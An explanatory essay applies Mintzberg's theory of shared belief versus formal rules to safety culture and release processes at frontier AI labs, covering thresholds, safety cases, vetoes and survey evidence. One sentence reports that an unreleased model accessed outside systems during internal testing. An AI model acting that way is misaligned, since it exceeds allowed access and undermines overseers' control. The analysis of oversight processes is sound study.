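# Safety culture and formal safety processes at AI labs: Mintzberg's thesis on ideology and control

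## What did Mintzberg claim about shared belief and formal control?

Henry Mintzberg, a professor of management at McGill University in Montreal, has written since the 1970s about what holds organisations together, including shared belief. When members strongly believe in their organisation's mission, he argued, they need fewer written rules and less supervision, because they already want to do most of what the rules would require. He also argued that some people inside organisations have reasons to resist such belief, including the specialists who design the rules. His examples were factories, hospitals, communes and political parties. The argument is also relevant to companies that build advanced AI, which rely partly on their staff's convictions and partly on written procedures to keep their products from doing serious harm.

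Suppose an engineer at one of these companies reruns a test the evening before a new model's public release. The test measures how much the model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, and the score has risen slightly. It is still below the level at which the company's written policy requires extra safeguards, and the release reviewers have already approved the model. She might call the head of the project anyway because all her colleagues would do the same and would think badly of her for going home. Or she might call because a procedure requires her to report any late change in a score to a designated person with authority to hold the release. If the company can rely on her conscience and that of her colleagues, does it still need the procedure?

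A frontier lab is a company of this kind, one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how people treat danger when no rule or supervisor directs them. A formal safety process, such as the release review in the example, is a written procedure with assigned duties, required evidence and a recorded decision.

Mintzberg wrote about organisational ideology, meaning a system of beliefs about an organisation's mission that binds its members and sets it apart from other organisations. In recent work he prefers the phrase "compelling culture". An ideology need not concern danger. Staff who believe that the world urgently needs their product also share a mission, and that belief may make them less careful. His argument therefore applies to safety only where the members' shared beliefs include care about danger.

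### Ways of coordinating work

Mintzberg's claim about shared belief grew out of his more general account of coordination in *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979). Any organised activity requires people to divide the work into tasks and then coordinate those tasks, and he thought there were only a few ways to coordinate them. He introduced these through an invented potter, Ms. Raku.

In Mintzberg's example, Ms. Raku starts out making pottery alone in her basement, with nothing to coordinate. When she hires Miss Bisque to prepare the clay, the two coordinate by talking (mutual adjustment). Three more assistants come from the local pottery school and fit in at once, because their training has already taught them what to do (standardisation of skills). With seven people in the studio, and so 21 possible pairs, informal talk breaks down, and one day a whole kiln of planters comes out the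 wrong colour. Miss Bisque becomes studio manager, gives the others instructions and watches what they do (direct supervision). Later, an analyst divides production into assembly lines with written instructions for each step (standardisation of work processes). By the end, Ms. Raku heads a company with three divisions and lets them choose their own methods as long as their quarterly profit and growth meet the budget (standardisation of outputs).

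Mintzberg argues that as work grows more complicated, organisations tend to move from mutual adjustment to supervision and then to some form of standardisation. They return to mutual adjustment when the work is too novel to standardise. His example is the first moon landing, which took thousands of specialists although nobody could know at the outset exactly what needed doing. Work on a new AI model is somewhat similar, because the people who train it cannot fully predict what it will be able to do.

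The same book divides an organisation into five parts. The operating core does the basic work, like the assemblers in a car factory or the professors in a university. The strategic apex (the chief executive and a few others) is responsible for the whole organisation, and a chain of managers called the middle line connects it to the operating core. Support staff run services outside the main flow of work, from the legal office to the cafeteria. The technostructure consists of analysts who design the standards by which other people work. In Mintzberg's account, these analysts take no direct part in the basic work, although their job may include planning it, redesigning it or training the operating core. Supervisors, when they first appear, take some control over the work from the operators, and analysts later take some from the supervisors as well.

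The book gives less space to belief. One chapter pairs indoctrination with training, and Mintzberg at first treats missionary organisations, which shared belief holds together, as variants of two of his five main types. He waits until the last two pages to ask whether they deserve a sixth type, whose members coordinate through shared norms. He calls this mechanism socialisation or, to match the names of his other mechanisms, the standardisation of norms, and he makes ideology a sixth part of the organisation. He presents the idea half jokingly, through a story in which Ms. Raku falls in the mud at a ground-breaking ceremony, realises that making pots matters more than making money, and renames her firm Potters of the Earth. A year later, his article *Structure in 5's* still listed five parts and five mechanisms, without norms among them. He made the missionary organisation a full type only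 in his writing on power in the 1980s.

### From a written rule to a shared norm

Standardising skills lets an organisation control work through people's training instead of written rules. Mintzberg gives the example of a surgeon and an anaesthesiologist, who hardly need to speak while they remove an appendix because each knows from training what the other will do. He also borrows a case from colonial history, in which kings could not supervise distant governors because letters took months to arrive, and could not specify the governors' work or its results in advance. The kings therefore sent men they had trained themselves. These governors seemed to act on their own, but the kings had already shaped much of their behaviour through training.

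Shared norms extend this from what people know how to do to what they think is worth doing. A new member takes on the organisation's beliefs and later faces a decision that no supervisor can see and no rule covers. She asks which choice would serve the mission and, because her colleagues hold the same beliefs, chooses roughly what they would have chosen. Her colleagues come to expect this and stop checking. A rule requiring the same choice would now change nothing, so managers can drop it or never write it. In his 1979 book, Mintzberg concludes that a missionary organisation can spread decisions very widely because others can trust its operators to pursue its goals without central control.

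In *Power and Organization Life Cycles*, Mintzberg (1984) makes the same point in terms of power. Members who have absorbed the ideology become highly loyal to it and can share power more or less equally. He argues that this "normative control" sharply reduces internal politics and discourages both personal orders from a leader and bureaucratic rules.

On this account, economists would call shared belief and written rules substitutes, because strengthening one lowers the value of the other. Mintzberg himself calls his original five mechanisms only "somewhat substitutable" and adds that most organisations mix all five. Even the most automated factory needs supervisors and informal talk, because machines break down and workers fail to turn up. He cites the electricity grid of the northeastern United States and Canada, which ran automatically without an effective means of override and failed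 in the great blackout of 1965. His argument does not imply that a committed organisation can do without procedures altogether. It concerns how much an organisation relies on each form of control, and he did not establish by measurement whether real organisations trade one for the other.

The comparison with skills also makes norms seem a little more reliable than they are. A surgeon's training is long and specific, and examiners test it, whereas a conviction that safety matters is much vaguer. Two engineers may sincerely share this conviction and still disagree about whether a small rise in a test score justifies waking the head of the project, in which case the shared norm has not coordinated their work. Conviction also doesn't supply information, so an engineer who never hears about the score will not act on it, however much she cares about safety.

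Applying the idea to AI raises another difficulty. In 1979 Mintzberg wrote that the work of missionary organisations is often simple and routine. The cases he listed in 1984 include American religious communes, the traditional Israeli kibbutzim, a volunteer foundation that fought polio, and the Chinese Cultural Revolution. None was a company of highly paid scientists. The Cultural Revolution also shows that shared conviction can remove restraints that people would have been better off keeping.

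### How members come to share a belief

*Culture and Conflict*, a text adapted from Mintzberg's 2023 book, describes how a compelling culture grows in stages. It begins with a founding sense of mission, often around a charismatic leader. This is easier in a new organisation, which has no procedures or traditions to get in the way and whose members can know one another well. The beliefs then spread through precedents and stories. People make decisions together, some of those decisions become traditions, and the best stories turn into what Mintzberg calls sagas. Finally, members reinforce the culture by bringing in newcomers, who must come to identify with the existing traditions to stay.

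Mintzberg (1983), in *Power in and around organizations*, distinguished four ways members come to identify with an organisation. Identification is natural when the organisation's beliefs attract the newcomer. It is selected when the organisation picks recruits who already fit, or promotes the members who show the strongest loyalty. It is evoked when the organisation produces commitment through informal socialisation and formal indoctrination. It is calculated when members go along because they benefit from doing so.

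Calculated identification is the weakest of the four kinds, and the awkward one for a frontier lab. Suppose a lab pays very well and also asks applicants about their views on the dangers of AI. Applicants who sincerely worry and those who have learned what to say will give similar answers, and they may behave alike for years, until they face a decision in which caution goes against their own interests. The case for dropping a rule depends entirely on what people do when nobody is enforcing it, so a manager would need to know which kind of identification she is relying on, and she may have no good way to find out.

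Building a compelling culture is also slow, and destroying one is easier. Mintzberg writes that such a culture is hard to change once people have built it, "But not to kill."

### Who resists a strong ideology, and why

Mintzberg made two claims about resistance, which concern different people and rest on different reasons. They are easy to confuse because both involve conflict between an ideology and people with specialised knowledge.

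In 1983, Mintzberg argued that the analysts in an organisation's technostructure resist ideology because it reduces the need for the controls they design. This follows from his 1979 description of analysts, who press for standardised procedures "in order to increase [their] influence". A footnote in the 1979 work suggests that the modern obsession with organisational change comes partly from ambitious technostructures that want to survive. When colleagues all do the right thing unprompted, an analyst has less to do and less say over how they do it. This interest in formal controls comes with the job, so an analyst can have it without doubting the mission.

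Mintzberg wrote in 1984 that members of an organisation held together by shared belief tend to discourage expertise, because experts acquire a higher status and the ideology presumes that members are equals. In what he called a meritocracy, experts hold power because the organisation cannot survive without their skills. These experts tend to discourage a strong ideology because the equality it calls for threatens their standing. He added that highly trained people can easily move elsewhere, and so feel more loyalty to their profession than to their employer.

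Reading "technostructure" as "technical staff" is therefore an easy mistake. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith coined the word in 1967 for a much broader group, including managers and scientists, whose knowledge gave them power over large corporations. Mintzberg narrowed it to analysts who standardise other people's work. His definition includes accountants who set budget targets and trainers in the personnel department, but not scientists who train AI models.

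Where scientists belong depends on the organisation. Mintzberg places the research laboratory of a typical manufacturing firm among its support staff, because the firm's basic work is making things. At a university, research is the basic work, so professors belong to the operating core. A frontier lab resembles a university in this respect, so most of its researchers and engineers belong there too. The table below roughly sorts the jobs at such a lab by his definitions. It includes the safety framework, a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them.

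| Part of the organisation | Typical jobs at a frontier lab |
|---|---|
| Strategic apex | Chief executive, founders and senior executives with responsibility for the whole company |
| Middle line | Heads of research and engineering teams |
| Operating core | Researchers who train and study models; engineers who build the software and run the tests |
| Technostructure | Authors of the safety framework; designers of release reviews; people who set test thresholds or audit compliance; trainers and recruiters |
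| Support staff | Lawyers, press officers, office services |

If the 1983 claim holds at such a company, we would expect the people who design release reviews to be wary of colleagues who propose to rely on trust. If the 1984 claim holds, we would expect friction elsewhere, for instance between eminent researchers and colleagues who think a junior employee's worry about a model deserves the same hearing as a senior scientist's. Either kind of friction could appear without the other.

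Mintzberg's scheme contains another prediction about researchers, which may matter more for safety than the two above. In his 1979 account, operators push for control through professional skills because it leaves them the most autonomy. In the meritocracy he described in 1984, experts discourage both bureaucratic controls and ideology. By this reasoning, a lab's scientists have a motive to resist formal reviews as well as a shared ideology. Finding out how lab staff have actually behaved requires evidence beyond Mintzberg's theory.

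The theory fits some of the jobs only loosely. Someone who studies dangerous capabilities in the morning may draft the threshold for them in the afternoon, and so belong to both the operating core and the technostructure. Mintzberg counts recruiters as analysts because they help to standardise skills, yet an organisation that selects its members for their beliefs depends on recruiters to do the selecting, so a strong ideology would give them more work. The 1983 claim seems most plausible for people who write procedures, and much less plausible for everyone the definition covers. It may also fail because a person who takes a job writing safety policy at an AI company quite possibly chose it out of concern about AI, and might be one of the company's firmest believers.

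### Outsiders, insiders and the passage of time

The 1984 article places the missionary and the meritocracy in a larger typology. Mintzberg sorts organisations by how much power outsiders, such as owners or governments, hold over them and by what kind of influence prevails among insiders. Six of the combinations seem basic to him.

| Type | Outsiders | What prevails inside |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | One dominant outsider, or several acting together | Formal standards that serve the outsider's goals |
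| Closed system | Passive | Formal standards, run by the organisation's own administrators |
| Autocracy | Passive | The personal orders of one leader |
| Missionary | Passive | Shared ideology |
| Meritocracy | Passive | The skills and knowledge of experts |
| Political arena | Divided among rivals | Conflict |

A frontier lab could plausibly show traits of several rows, with a powerful founder, indispensable experts, a declared mission and investors who have put in very large sums. Mintzberg calls such mixtures hybrids and expects significant conflict in them, but he does not think they must work badly. A symphony orchestra, for example, combines the conductor's personal authority with the musicians' expertise and functions despite the tension between them.

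One of Mintzberg's predictions is that a dominant outsider encourages bureaucracy. An outsider who wants to control an organisation without managing it day to day will appoint the chief executive, set measurable goals, and hold the chief executive to them. To meet those goals, the chief executive imposes formal controls lower in the organisation. Mintzberg cites six studies that link outside control to centralised or formalised structures. If the same happens at AI companies, a lab under a strong regulator or a dominant investor should adopt more written procedures whatever its staff believe. An observer therefore could not infer from the lab's many rules that its staff's shared beliefs were weak.

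Mintzberg also predicts that people who share a strong ideology resist outside influence, because the belief unites them. His example is an elite French furniture maker whose employees fought an American parent company's efforts to impose bureaucratic control and convert the firm to ordinary mass production. He regards the combination of a dominant outsider and a strong internal ideology as less common and less stable than the six basic types. At an AI lab, such resistance could help safety if staff held out against an investor who wanted a hasty release, but harm it if they treated an outside inspector as an intruder who did not understand them.

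Mintzberg also writes that a missionary organisation "may be predisposed to changing the world, but seldom itself", because its members treat a strong ideology as sacrosanct. He contrasts this with the closed system, where junior administrators can overthrow senior ones and keep the structure, and with the meritocracy, where newer experts can displace established ones. The missionary organisation has no comparable means of renewal, so if its members share a mistaken view of which dangers matter, their agreement will tend to make the mistake harder to correct.

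Mintzberg also arranges the six types in a life cycle. Organisations usually form as autocracies under a founder. Many then develop into instruments or missionaries, mature as closed systems or meritocracies, and decline into political arenas. The step from autocracy to missionary comes most naturally after a charismatic founder leaves, when those who remain turn the founder's charisma into norms and traditions. Until then, the leader tolerates an ideology only as long as it revolves around the leader. On this account, much of the apparent ideology at a lab still run by its founders may come from them, and whether it can outlast them is not yet known. Mintzberg expects organisations that depend heavily on technical skill to move early to meritocracy instead.

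Missionary organisations that survive tend to turn into closed systems. Time weakens belief, "converting enthusiasm into obligation, traditions into dogmas, norms into rules", while the administrators every organisation needs gain influence. The kibbutzim tried to prevent this by rotating people through administrative posts. Growth makes it harder to prevent. An organisation that wants to spread its mission widely may have to build an elaborate administration to get the resources and scale it needs, and lose much of its inspiration as a result. One that withdraws to protect its beliefs risks running out of money or members. A similar dilemma seems to arise in AI, where a group that hopes to influence how the technology develops needs enormous amounts of capital and computing power to take part at all.

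This part of the theory is in slight tension with the idea that belief replaces rules. Strong norms make rules less necessary at first, but over time the norms become rules, which administrators apply after the conviction behind them has faded. A lab that skipped formal procedures because it relied on its early culture would then write them when fewer of its members remembered their purpose.

### Pure types and useful conflict

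Mintzberg repeatedly warned against taking his models literally. In 1979 he asked readers to treat every sentence about his types of structure as an overstatement. In the 1984 article he answered "yes and no" to the question of whether the six types exist, because no organisation is as simple as a type, but each type reflects a leading tendency in some organisations at certain points in their development. He offered the life cycle as one model among many and conceded that the evidence on how organisations decline was sparse. In his 2023 book, *Understanding Organizations Finally*, he described what scholars call ideal types as "really pure types, since there is nothing ideal about them".

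The caveat makes the theory hard to refute, perhaps too hard. A tendency that appears in some organisations at some times rules out very little, so a single lab that fits none of the types would not refute it. The directional claims are easier to test. Other things being equal, organisations with stronger shared belief should have fewer formal controls, and the people who design those controls should be less committed to the belief than their colleagues are.

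Mintzberg's later writing also softens the picture of the missionary organisation as stuck with its convictions. His 1984 article already accepted that conflict can displace an outmoded leadership or force through changes that people need but resist. In 2023 he goes further, arguing that authority tends to pass a single point of view up the hierarchy, often the one that those in charge are known to favour. He adds that established experts defend their paradigms and that a compelling culture rests on firmly established beliefs. When all the legitimate kinds of influence favour one side of an issue, someone may have to use illegitimate ones to get the other side heard. By illegitimate he means politics, or activity outside the accepted channels, such as a whistleblower exposing an abusive boss. Such conflict can open up a closed culture, while a strong culture keeps conflict from tearing the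 organisation apart.

The engineer with the rising test score could also face a problem that neither the shared norm nor the written procedure covered. Her colleagues may all sincerely believe that the model is safe enough, and the procedure may give the same result. If she is right and they are wrong, correcting the mistake depends on whether she is willing to make trouble and whether the others will put up with it. Mintzberg does not say how much trouble an organisation should tolerate.

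## Which jobs do formal safety processes do at an AI lab?

Mintzberg treated written rules mainly as a way to get people to do what their organisation needs. At a frontier lab, written rules also have other uses, and shared belief could replace the rules much more easily for some of these uses than for others.

Besides their safety frameworks, the labs use three main kinds of formal safety process. In a safety case, staff argue from evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. In a release review, named people decide whether to release a model. In a system card, the lab reports its tests to the public when it releases the model.

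### Thresholds, reviews and system cards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development for a model that reaches Critical.

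Before a release, OpenAI's testers run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel can conclude that the model is below the threshold, conclude that the model has crossed it, or ask for slower and more thorough tests. A model that has crossed the threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The panel then makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic, another frontier lab, has similar reports in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

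Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, follows a similar plan under different names. A Critical Capability Level is the minimum capability at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each level because a model might otherwise cross one between rounds of testing. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, and the company releases it only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Google DeepMind does not name that body. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new version an improvement overall but called its section on governance thin.

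For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each area and the reasoning behind its decision, though it may redact details to protect safety or intellectual property. Readers of a system card can check whether the reported results support the decision, but they have to trust that the lab's staff ran the tests carefully.

### How a safety case works

Safety cases come from older hazardous industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as releasing it. The table shows the parts of a very small safety case, with invented figures.

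| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Selling access to the model does not meaningfully raise the chance that a novice makes a known biological weapon. |
| Argument | The model refuses nearly all dangerous requests, and a monitor catches most of the dangerous answers that slip through. Too little help reaches anyone to matter. |
| Evidence | Hired testers got a dangerous answer in 2% of attempts. On a separate set of dangerous conversations, the monitor flagged 90%. |
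| Stated assumptions | The testers were as skilled as real attackers. Requests that fool the model are no likelier than others to fool the monitor. Staff act on a flag in time. |

If the second assumption holds, one attempt in 500 produces a dangerous answer that nobody notices (2% times 10%). But a disguise that gets past the model may well get past the monitor too, and in the worst case the figure is one in 50. The figure also applies only to a single attempt. If refused requests carry no penalty, a patient attacker can keep asking until the model answers, and the monitor will still miss that answer one time in ten. A reviewer can find these weaknesses because the author had to write down the reasoning and assumptions as well as the test results.

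In the simplest safety case, a lab argues that its model is too weak to be dangerous, even without safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were not dangerous, but that it expected more dangerous models soon. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable of serious harm. Westover expects that judgements will be unprincipled and made under heavy pressure to continue, and that companies will carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. This objection doesn't apply to the argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous, but labs will be able to use that argument less often as models improve.

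In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

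### Telling colleagues and speaking up

Formal safety processes coordinate people's work, which is the job Mintzberg mainly had in mind. Under OpenAI's framework, testers know that their results go to the Safety Advisory Group, and the group knows that its recommendation goes to the chief executive. People who all care about danger could manage much of this by talking. They might also do better than a procedure in situations its writers didn't foresee, since someone who understands why the rules exist can work out whom to warn when none applies. But talking works less well as a group grows. It stopped being enough in Ms. Raku's studio at seven people, and a lab with a thousand staff has 499,500 possible pairs, so a worried engineer there may not know that the person who needs her result exists.

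Shared belief also gives staff a good reason to raise concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff to raise AI safety concerns that discussion has failed to resolve, so the company apparently expects colleagues to settle most of them in conversation. The policy counts isolating a person who spoke up as retaliation, but a rule can't do much about whom people invite to lunch, and colleagues' habits probably matter more here than the policy's wording. Shared belief is less reliable when the concern is about the belief itself. An employee who thinks her lab has misjudged which dangers matter needs a channel that works without her colleagues' agreement.

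### Lines drawn before the launch

A threshold is useful because staff chose it before they knew whether a model would cross it. By launch week, the company may have announced a date, and hundreds of people may have worked towards it for months. People in that position can sincerely find reasons why a worrying score doesn't count, even if they care about safety as much as before.

Some norms bind as firmly as any rule. Few surgeons would operate drunk, whatever the pressure, even if the hospital had no policy on it. But while everybody can recognise a drunk surgeon, nobody can tell by looking that a model has become dangerous in biology. Somebody has to choose a test and a score, and once colleagues have agreed on the score in advance and written it down, they have the beginnings of a formal process.

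Written commitments have weaknesses too, because the labs that make them can loosen them. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. When Google DeepMind judges how much risk a release would add, it likewise considers what other companies' models can already do and how well protected they are.

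Events in 2026 tested OpenAI's commitments. In its 2025 framework, the company had committed to halting development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model called Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model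 was Critical and still linked to the 2025 announcement of the framework.

The old threshold seems to have constrained OpenAI somewhat, since the company publicised an ambiguous result and accepted real setbacks. But the pause may have been a response to an incident in which an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal testing. OpenAI also set only the trigger in advance in its 2025 framework. It left the safeguards for a Critical model to work out later, and by then it had a model it wanted to release.

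### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on a release. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it. OpenAI's framework therefore makes clear who is responsible for a release but gives the safety reviewers no veto.

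OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines are stricter. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says that the reviewers of each safety case include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

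In a strongly committed group, anyone might feel entitled to call a halt, and colleagues would be more likely to respect it. But when everyone may stop a release, each person can assume that a better-informed colleague would already have done so. Whoever speaks up also answers personally for the delay, whereas the whole group shares the blame for going ahead. Naming one person settles whose job it is to stop a release, but the veto is worth very little if that person never dares to use it. The automatic pause works without anyone needing courage or conviction in the moment, as long as the engineers leave it switched on.

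### Evidence, records and other readers

Committed staff want to know whether a model is dangerous, so they will often test it without orders. They may well test it less once they feel sure it is safe, which is when a requirement matters most. One remedy in the September guidelines is to have another member of staff write a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it. The writer need not have any doubts beforehand. Shared belief depends on people agreeing, so it can't easily produce this kind of opposition.

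Still, people who must produce evidence can do so badly, and bad work is unusually hard to spot in tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools might draw more out of it later. A careless tester therefore tends to get a low score, which looks like good news. It's much harder to write a procedure that makes testers curious about the result than one that makes them run the test.

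OpenAI has also committed to documenting the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, the group's decisions and its reasons. Shared beliefs are a poor substitute for this record, because people forget and staff leave. The sagas that Mintzberg describes would preserve the decisions that make good stories, but probably not the arguments on the losing side. A lab could make careful note-taking part of its culture, as many scientists do, but later readers would still rely on the written notes.

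Belief substitutes least well for checking by other people. Colleagues who share a belief tend to miss the same problems, and outsiders cannot directly see how sincerely they hold it. At OpenAI, any employee can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, so someone on another team can question a decision. People outside the company can read the system card, and the law may require more. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties, while calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

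### An invented release decision

This case and its numbers are invented. A lab plans to release a model in five days. Its testers have asked the model 100 questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures, which is knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The model answered 57 correctly. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about five points in either direction. A fault in the testing software also cut off some of the longer answers and marked them wrong. Without the fault, the score would be 63. Extra safeguards would take three weeks to build.

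Suppose first that the staff care deeply about safety and the lab has no written process. The tester reads the model's answers because the score of 57 puzzles her. She notices that some stop in mid-sentence, fixes the fault, runs the test again and gets 63. By evening she has told everyone she can think of, and they drop what they are doing to meet. Nobody knows whether 63 is too high, because they never chose a limit. One colleague thinks the questions are easier than real laboratory work. Another says that a rival's model would probably do as well, and a third that hospitals are waiting for this one. All three are sincere. The head of the project asks whether anyone wants to call off the launch, and after a silence they agree to release on time and watch closely. No one takes notes. When the next model scores 68 six months later, people remember 63 as an acceptable score.

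Suppose the lab has a written process but its staff don't much care. The policy requires extra safeguards at a score of 60. The tester enters 57 without opening the answers, and writes "none" in the form's section on the test's limitations. The reviewers see a number below 60 and recommend release within a few minutes, and the chief executive signs. Everyone has followed the procedure, but the model is released without safeguards that the lab's policy should have required. The answers stay on file, though, so an auditor could later find the fault and see who approved the release.

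If the software had worked, the second lab would have stopped at 63, while the first would still have been arguing. At 90, the first lab would almost certainly have stopped too. Its staff's convictions were not enough to stop it near the threshold, where sincere people could disagree, and the second lab's procedure failed because its form could not catch the error. This case is invented, so it can't show how often real labs end up in either position.

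A better procedure would help the second lab somewhat. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to prompt closer analysis before a model reaches the capability threshold. OpenAI acted on a result because it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, so anyone who thought the model was below the threshold had to prove it. If the second lab had set an alert at 50 and required staff to review the answers once a model reached it, the indifferent tester would have had to open the file, but he might still have missed that some answers stopped mid-sentence.

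## Do strong norms replace formal controls in organisations that have been studied?

Mintzberg did not test his claim, but other researchers have studied similar claims in banks, factories, hospitals and a business school. Few of them measured exactly what he wrote about, so this section begins with what a proper test would look like.

### A test for substitutes and complements

Let S be an organisation's level of safety, F the amount of formal control it uses and C the strength of a culture that values safety. A simple model of how they are related is

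S = a + bF + cC + dFC

where a, b, c and d are numbers that researchers estimate from data. One more unit of formal control then raises safety by b + dC. If d is negative, the gain shrinks as the culture gets stronger, and the two are substitutes. If d is positive, the gain grows, and they are complements.

Suppose S is the number of serious errors a lab catches in a year and b is 4 (the figures here are invented). If d is −1, an extra review catches four more errors where C is 0 but only one more where C is 3, because committed staff would have caught the other three anyway. If d is +1, the same review catches seven more errors where C is 3, because committed staff do it properly instead of just filling in the form.

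Mintzberg's text most directly supports the claim that organisations with strong beliefs *use* less formal control. That could be true for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a commune may have few rules because it is small or because its members dislike being told what to do. To know whether it *needs* less formal control, we would have to know what would happen if it added or dropped a rule, which we can't learn by counting the rules it has.

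"Needs less" is also ambiguous. Suppose d is +1, a is 0 and c is 5, and managers will be satisfied once S reaches 20. With no safety culture, they need five units of formal control. Where C is 2, they need fewer than two, even though each unit raises S by more. So a strong culture can let managers reach a fixed target with fewer rules even when culture and rules are complements. Managers who want as much safety as they can reasonably get would instead keep the rules, since the rules work better in their organisation than in one with a weaker culture. It is hard to say what the fixed target would be at a lab whose worst failures could kill thousands of people.

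### Clans and premises

*Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (1980), by the management scholar William Ouchi, sets out the best-known theory of when belief can replace rules. People who work together want to know that what they get is fair for what they give, and checking this takes time and money. Ouchi argued that the most efficient way to check depends on how far people's goals diverge and how hard it is to judge each person's contribution.

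| Form of control | People's goals | Judging one person's contribution | What guides decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Differ widely | Easy | Prices |
| Bureaucracy | Differ to some extent | Fairly hard | Rules |
| Clan | Largely agree | Very hard | Traditions |

His example of a clan is the kind of Japanese firm that hired inexperienced workers, taught them to accept its goals as their own, and paid them by length of service and number of dependants. Such a firm did not need to measure performance to direct its employees. Someone who understands a clan's traditions can work out from them what to do in a case that no rule covers, which is very close to what Mintzberg says about norms.

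Ouchi thought these conditions were rare. Newcomers need years to learn traditions that nobody has written down, and high turnover interrupts the learning. Clan members judge one another by subtle signals that close colleagues can read but could not use to prove anything to anyone else, so they have little defence against someone who exploits their trust. He suggested that partial socialisation, combined with rules or prices, might work in more kinds of organisation.

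Ouchi's argument is also about the cost of cooperation. Applied to safety, it doesn't show that shared belief works well where performance is hard to judge, even though rules may work badly there. Ouchi also considered organisations in which goals diverge and nobody can judge performance. He speculated that control in them is largely ceremonial, and that they survive because society believes in their purpose. A lab could end up like this if its staff disagreed about how much safety matters and could not tell good safety work from bad. *Transaction costs, clans and corporate culture* (1993) criticised his economic account of clans, examining case studies in which other mechanisms seemed to be at work.

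In *Complex Organizations*, the sociologist Charles Perrow described three ways to control people's decisions. A superior can give direct orders or set rules and routines. An organisation's leaders can also influence the premises on which people decide, by shaping what they notice, which options occur to them and what words they use. Perrow thought this last kind of control mattered most where work is not routine. It is the hardest to see, because people experience the result as their own judgement.

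Perrow's idea implies that F and C are less separate than the equation suggests. A new employee who reads OpenAI's framework learns which three areas to test, and probably also comes to believe that the danger lies in those areas. A written rule can therefore produce a shared belief, including a mistaken one.

### Surveys of project teams

Kreutzer, Cardinal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal and Informal Control as Complement or Substitute*, estimated an equation of roughly this form, with business performance in place of safety. They surveyed senior executives in Germany, Austria and Switzerland about their firms' growth projects, such as developing a product or entering a new market, and got usable answers from 184 firms. Seven questions measured formal control, for instance whether top managers checked that teams followed procedures and met deadlines. Four measured informal control through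 feedback, praise, encouragement and stories about past successes and failures. The executives also rated, from one to seven, how well the teams had met 11 goals.

The counterpart of d was positive, at 0.17 with a standard error of 0.04. Including it meant the model explained 42% of the differences in performance, up from 36%. Kreutzer and colleagues then accounted for how exploratory the projects were, meaning how much they drew on knowledge new to the firm. The table shows how much the performance score changed with one standard deviation more formal control. "Little" and "much" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

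| Type of project | Little informal control | Much informal control |
|---|---|---|
| Less exploratory | −0.06 | +0.40 |
| More exploratory | +0.02 | +0.12 |

In the less exploratory projects (top row), formal control went with better performance only where managers also used plenty of informal control. In the more exploratory ones (bottom row), the difference was too small to tell apart from chance. When the researchers separated two kinds of novelty, new markets accounted for the weaker result in exploratory projects and new technology did not. The bottom row looks more relevant to a lab because training a new AI model is exploratory work, but that work is novel mainly in its technology, so the top row may be relevant too.

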